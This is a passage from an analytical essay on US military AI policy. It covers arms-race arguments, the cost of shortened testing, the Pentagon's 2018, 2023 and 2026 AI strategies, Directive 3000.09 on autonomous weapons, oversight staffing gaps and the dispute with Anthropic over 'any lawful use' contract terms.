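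Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, made a related argument in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scholars generally use "arms race" for rivals who increase their military spending unusually fast in response to each other, and Scharre found AI spending too small to qualify. The Chinese figures fit that view, since even the $1.6 billion estimate is less than 1 percent of China's official 2021 defense budget of $209 billion. Scharre did think military competition in AI was real and risky. He worried that militaries that believed in a race would skimp on testing and field systems that cause accidents.

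*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, separates the dangers of a race from the dangers of talking about one. Officials who are convinced that a rival is about to win have less patience for consultation and safety work, and start to see cooperation as naive. Talk of a race can have this effect even if the rival is not racing, and it may lead the rival's officials to speed up. This mechanism is plausible, but its effect is hard to separate from what Chinese and American officials would have done anyway.

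The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, gave the main answer to such doubts in its 2021 final report. Its vice chair was Bob Work, the founder of Project Maven. The commissioners argued that America was unprepared for the AI era and that rivals would use AI whatever Washington called the contest. They said a military without AI would be unable to defend itself, because people cannot respond quickly enough to attacks at machine speed. They wanted the Department to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They admitted, in a line CSET quoted, that judging the security effects of AI at any one moment is like trying to catch "lightning in a bottle".

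The commission makes a strong case against ignoring AI, but neither Scharre nor Roff proposed that the Pentagon do so. The commissioners also recommended more investment in testing, and talks with China and Russia about keeping nuclear launch decisions under human control. Someone can accept most of their report and still reject the idea that delay is the main danger.

More recent defenders have better evidence and more varied advice. Probasco and colleagues believe China's short deadlines should push the Pentagon to reform its purchasing and experiment faster. Their six other recommendations include deceiving and resisting Chinese sensors, keeping export controls on advanced chips, improving detection of deepfakes, and talking to Beijing about AI that advises commanders. If the PLA uses AI to find American submarines, making the submarines harder to find may help more than giving the Pentagon's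 staff better software. Export controls have limits. McFaul said the range of technologies in the contract data showed America's "limited ability" to constrain China's military modernization, according to CSET.

### How fear of losing shortens testing

Suppose a targeting system is ready except for six more months of tests, which would reduce the chance of a serious failure from 10 percent to 2 percent. Fielding it now adds 8 percentage points of risk and helps only if a war starts during those six months. If the chance of that is 2 percent, the system's value in the war would have to be more than four times the harm from a failure to justify fielding it early. These numbers are invented, but a commander has to make the same comparison, weighing the chance of needing the system early, times its value, against the added chance of failure, times the harm it would do.

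Fear of losing makes war seem closer and the rival's system seem better, so testing seems optional. If both sides shorten their tests for this reason, neither gains on the other and both end up with less reliable weapons.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a formal model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can give up some safety for speed. The danger grows with the hostility between the teams and, less obviously, with how much they know about one another's progress. But the model assumes that the winner takes everything. Armies adopt AI one system at a time, and a country that is six months late with a maintenance program can still catch up, so the pressure to cut corners ought to be weaker than in the model.

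The argument for speed is strongest in Ukraine. The country is already at war, so the benefit of fielding AI early is certain. If new guidance software fails, the usual loss is a cheap drone, and jamming would bring down many of those anyway, although software that picks its own targets can also kill the wrong people. The argument also works for office software whose mistakes are easy to notice and reverse. It is weakest for systems that advise leaders in a crisis, because war may be unlikely on any given day and a false alarm could start one. Probasco and colleagues warn that heavy Chinese reliance on AI advice could lead to miscalculation and escalation.

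In a January 2026 memo, the Department of War applied a single rule to all these cases: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. The rule may well be right for a drone that the enemy would jam anyway, but the memo offers no evidence that it is right for the other cases. RAND had warned in 2019 that methods for testing military AI were far from good enough.

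### The word "race" in 2018 and 2026

A word search of the two public texts gives an odd result.

| Word | 2018 summary | January 2026 memo |
|---|---|---|
| "China" | 1 | 0 |
| "Russia" | 1 | 0 |
| "race" | 0 | 5, once as "AI arms race" |
| "dominance" | 0 | 6 |

In 2018 the Department of Defense described an AI race without using the word "race". It wrote that "adversaries and competitors" were "aggressively working" to shape AI, and it warned what would happen if America failed to keep up. In a 2026 memo, the department used the word but no longer named China or Russia, though it may name them in the memo's secret annex.

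The memo does not explain the omission, but diplomacy is a likely reason. Less than three weeks earlier, the Department of War had released its China report, in which it promised more contact between the two militaries and wrote that America did not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China".

The memo describes military AI as "a race for the foreseeable future" but doesn't name the adversaries, which makes the claim harder to test. In 2018 a skeptic could at least look up what China and Russia were spending and fielding. With no rivals named, no finding about any particular country could show that the United States had moved fast enough.

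## Ethics, safety and the strategies of 2023 and 2026

In the 2018 summary, the Department promised to publish guiding principles for military AI. It kept that promise on 21 February 2020, when Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed a memo adopting five principles. Dana Deasy said in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* that they cover combat and noncombat uses. The Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) gave software that scans aerial images for targets as an example of one such use.

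The Defense Innovation Board wrote the first version of the principles over 12 months. It held two public listening sessions, three sessions with AI experts and two practical exercises with defense staff. It also met 13 times with a working group that included representatives of partner countries, according to the Board's *AI Principles*. The Department then reworded all five.

| Principle | What it means | What the Department changed |
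|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgment and care, and remain responsible for building and using AI | The board also made people responsible for "outcomes" |
| Equitable | The Department tries to keep unintended bias low | The board wrote "avoid", not "minimize", but meant only bias that harms people |
| Traceable | Staff understand how a system works and can audit its data and design | The board required this of "technical experts", the Department of "relevant personnel" |
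| Reliable | Each system has a defined use, and the Department tests it for that use throughout its life | The board wrote "robustness", the Department "effectiveness" |
| Governable | People can detect unintended effects and switch the system off | The board mentioned "escalatory" behavior and automatic shutdown |

Several of these edits give the Department more discretion. The most important deletion is "outcomes", which matters when a system does harm even though everyone followed the rules. Dropping "escalatory" matters less, since "unintended behavior" also covers escalation. The change to the bias principle weakens the verb but extends the principle to bias that hurts nobody.

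At the time, officials did not present ethics as an obstacle to adopting AI. The board argued that an advantage gained at the expense of American values would be "self-defeating", and Jack Shanahan predicted that the nation that successfully applied AI principles would lead in AI for many years.

### The 2022 plan for carrying out the principles

The Department still had to turn the principles into tests, contract terms and training. In May 2021 Deputy Secretary Hicks set six priorities, including governance, troops' trust in AI and the workforce. The Department's *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* followed in 2022. "Responsible AI" is the Department's name for its whole approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. According to a GAO report of 14 October 2026, the Pathway divided the work into 64 tasks and assigned each to an office. The Department expected this work to speed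 up adoption, because people hesitate to use systems they do not trust.

The CDAO was to write the guidance, while the services and agencies did most of the work with staff and money they had to find themselves, so progress depended on how much each of them cared. In April 2026, almost four years later, the CDAO's records still listed 29 of the 64 tasks as unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Department published its principles quickly but has only partly built the policies needed to apply them.

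### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

The strictest rules apply to weapons. In January 2023 the Department reissued its 2012 policy, Directive 3000.09, as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

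Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and keeps each attack within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get more input from the operator. Before the military fields the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the group reviews it again with test results and a full legal review.

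The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber operations, and it does not ban any type of autonomous weapon outright.

The 2023 text applies the five principles to weapons and requires technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain, which gives some force to the 2018 promises on principles and explainable AI. It does less for the promise on civilian casualties, because accounting for risks to non-targets is a precaution, while the Department had promised to look for ways AI could protect civilians.

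An official told the Department of Defense's news service that the revision was "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted a bigger change and criticized the Department for keeping the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without resolving its ambiguity. Some flexibility may be justified, because a gun that must stop a missile within seconds leaves less time for human deliberation than a drone searching a town. But flexible rules need outside scrutiny, and the Department has released little information that would allow it. When DefenseScoop asked in 2023 how the Department was carrying out the reviews, it would not explain, and in June 2026 DefenseScoop still described it as "largely unforthcoming" about them.

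### The political declaration of 2023

The promise to advocate global guidelines led to the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The State Department presented it in The Hague in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. Governments that endorse it agree to review the legality of military AI, put senior officials in charge of the most dangerous uses, train operators, test systems throughout their life cycles and keep the ability to shut them down. Much of this is the Pentagon's own policy, adapted for other countries.

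More than 50 countries had endorsed the American declaration by the end of 2024, but it is not legally binding, and China and Russia did not endorse it. The February version included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which American officials left out of the November text. The declaration may help allies who fight together trust one another's systems, but it does little to reduce the danger that rivals will cut corners on safety out of fear of each other.

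### The 2023 strategy put data first

In November 2023 the Department replaced the 2018 strategy with its *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*. The new strategy centered on a pyramid called the "AI hierarchy of needs", with good data at the base, analytics in the middle and responsible AI at the top. Data is at the base because better algorithms cannot make up for bad records. The JAIC had learned this from its helicopter project, and the Department now based its planning on it.

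The Department kept the 2018 goal of adopting AI everywhere, along with the emphasis on shared tools, skilled staff, outside partners and ethics. In 2018 it had relied on a new center to run projects and build a common platform, but by 2023 it wanted the services to run their own connected systems to common standards. It also described its intended results in military terms, including a better understanding of the battlefield, faster and more reliable strikes, and more efficient office work.

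GAO wrote that the services were to carry out the strategy according to how mature they judged their own AI work to be. This allowed for real differences between them, but it also let each service assess itself. In March 2024 the CDAO issued guidance that included a yearly check on whether the strategy needed revision, which satisfied one of GAO's earlier recommendations. But that November the DoD Office of Inspector General found the CDAO overdue in developing a plan to carry out the strategy (*Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, 2024).

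### The 2026 strategy put speed first

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the next strategy in a six-page memo dated 9 January 2026. He ordered the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force and named seven pace-setting projects. Several depend on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Pair elite combat units with technology companies to find and test ways of fighting with AI and against it |
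| Agent Network | Build AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve simulations and connect them more closely to development and operations |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Make deterrence more active and its effects easier to interpret; the memo gives no further detail |
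| GenAI.mil | Give about three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial AI models |
| Enterprise Agents | Develop AI agents for office work |

Each project has a single leader, who reports progress monthly and had six months to give users a first demonstration. Every service, combatant command and defense agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow the same approach.

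Hegseth also changed the rules for adopting AI. The CDAO must arrange for users to get the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and the Department must make this speed a main criterion when it buys AI. An office that refuses the CDAO's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. The Department will review the funding of military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

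The Department of War defends all this by arguing that commercial AI improves so quickly that a model can be out of date within months. Hegseth wanted small teams to compete, put their tools in front of troops and get feedback "within days not years", which he expected to work better than central planning. The failure of the Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's shared platform, gives that argument some support. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, also defended the office's move under the research chief, telling Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had let the CDAO "move much more quickly".

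Hegseth applied one standard of speed to very different systems. A new model every month is reasonable for drafting letters, but in Agent Network the same update could change which plans or targets the software recommends, and 30 days leaves little time to find out whether it has. Directive 3000.09 requires the military to test changes to a weapon's software even after the weapon enters service. But the directive and the five principles are policies, not statutes, so the new board appears to have the power to waive their requirements.

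Hegseth's judgment that delay is riskier than "imperfect alignment" is also hard to apply. AI researchers use "alignment" for how well a system's behavior matches what its makers and users intend. The memo does not define the word or set a limit on misalignment, even for weapons.

The memo keeps the term "Responsible AI" but changes its meaning. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth ruled out models with ideological "tuning" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. He gave the Department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. The memo neither repeals nor mentions the five principles, but Hegseth told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo.

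| | 2018 strategy | 2023 strategy | 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Adopt AI across the Department | Make better and faster decisions with data and AI | Become an "AI-first" fighting force |
| Lead office | JAIC | CDAO, under the deputy secretary | CDAO, under the research chief |
| Testing | Develop and share new methods | Check and improve systems in repeated cycles | Remove delays and experiment in the field |
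| Ethics | Publish principles and lead on safety | Responsible AI at the top of the pyramid | Lawful use and "objective" models |
| Measures of success | Almost none in public | Broad outcomes, with details left for later | Speed, usage and effect on missions |

The measures improve on the 2018 strategy, which RAND had faulted for lacking them. But none of Hegseth's metrics specifically counts errors or accidents, and "mission impact" will capture failures only if the CDAO defines it that way. Usage is also a weak metric because Hegseth tied future funding to it, which gives program managers a reason to push people to log in.

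### GenAI.mil and the responsible AI office

GenAI.mil is an obvious success for the 2026 strategy when measured by usage. The Department opened the site in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, seven years after Google's employees pushed the company to leave Project Maven. By July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users, more than half of the intended three million and far more than any earlier AI product from the Pentagon's central office.

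The benefit to those users is less clear. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that AI had greatly shortened the time staff need to write reports for Congress, according to Fortune (2026). Congress required about 1,400 such reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, so the time saved could be large. But Michael did not address the reports' accuracy, which matters because Congress uses them to oversee the Pentagon. Fortune also expressed doubt that AI could fix a department that has never passed an audit.

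The office in charge of responsible AI has grown much more slowly. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorized posts, according to GAO findings reported in Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the Department was restructuring their office. The council that coordinates responsible AI work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their part of the 2022 plan during that gap, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

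These problems began before Hegseth's memo, so the 2026 strategy did not cause them. The Department let its safety work lapse while the 2023 strategy, which put responsible AI at the top of its pyramid, was still in force.

GAO also asked ten services, commands and agencies about one AI project each, including automatic target recognition. Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the Department's responsible AI priorities, and four had not identified operational risks. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. GAO cautioned that ten projects out of at least 378 cannot show how common these gaps are. The Department agreed to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but GAO still lists both recommendations as open.

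The office that tests weapons under realistic conditions has shrunk too. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, and projected savings of $300 million a year. Staffing later recovered in part, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Under Directive 3000.09, the office sets test standards for autonomous weapons and judges whether the largest programs meet them. In 2018 the Department promised to "pioneer and share" new ways of testing AI, and it is hard to see how it can do that with a smaller staff and more systems to test.

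### Who sets the limits

The "any lawful use" rule led to a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for domestic mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Department would not accept such limits and designated the company a supply-chain risk, arguing that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply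 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The Department's own rules matter more if suppliers may not set limits, and those rules are changing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. It is not clear whether the Department met the deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Department would reduce the risk if the new version shortened testing or weakened human judgment.

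The directive covers weapons, but AI increasingly shapes decisions before anyone fires one, which is a good reason to update it. Software that drafts a target list for officers to approve is not an autonomous weapon under the 2023 definition, even if the officers accept nearly every suggestion. Agent Network could therefore influence many strikes without triggering the senior review. A House committee wants to close this gap by extending the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change."

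The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed in June to write the directive's review process into law, which would put it beyond the reach of the Barrier Removal Board. Its draft would require that operators be able to step in and stop an autonomous weapon, that the weapon keep records of how it selects targets, and that the Department log failures and near misses. It would also forbid the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee told the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to slow the Pentagon down. It gave much of the new testing work to the office that Hegseth had cut, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to reduce by a further two-thirds, the Arms Control Association noted.
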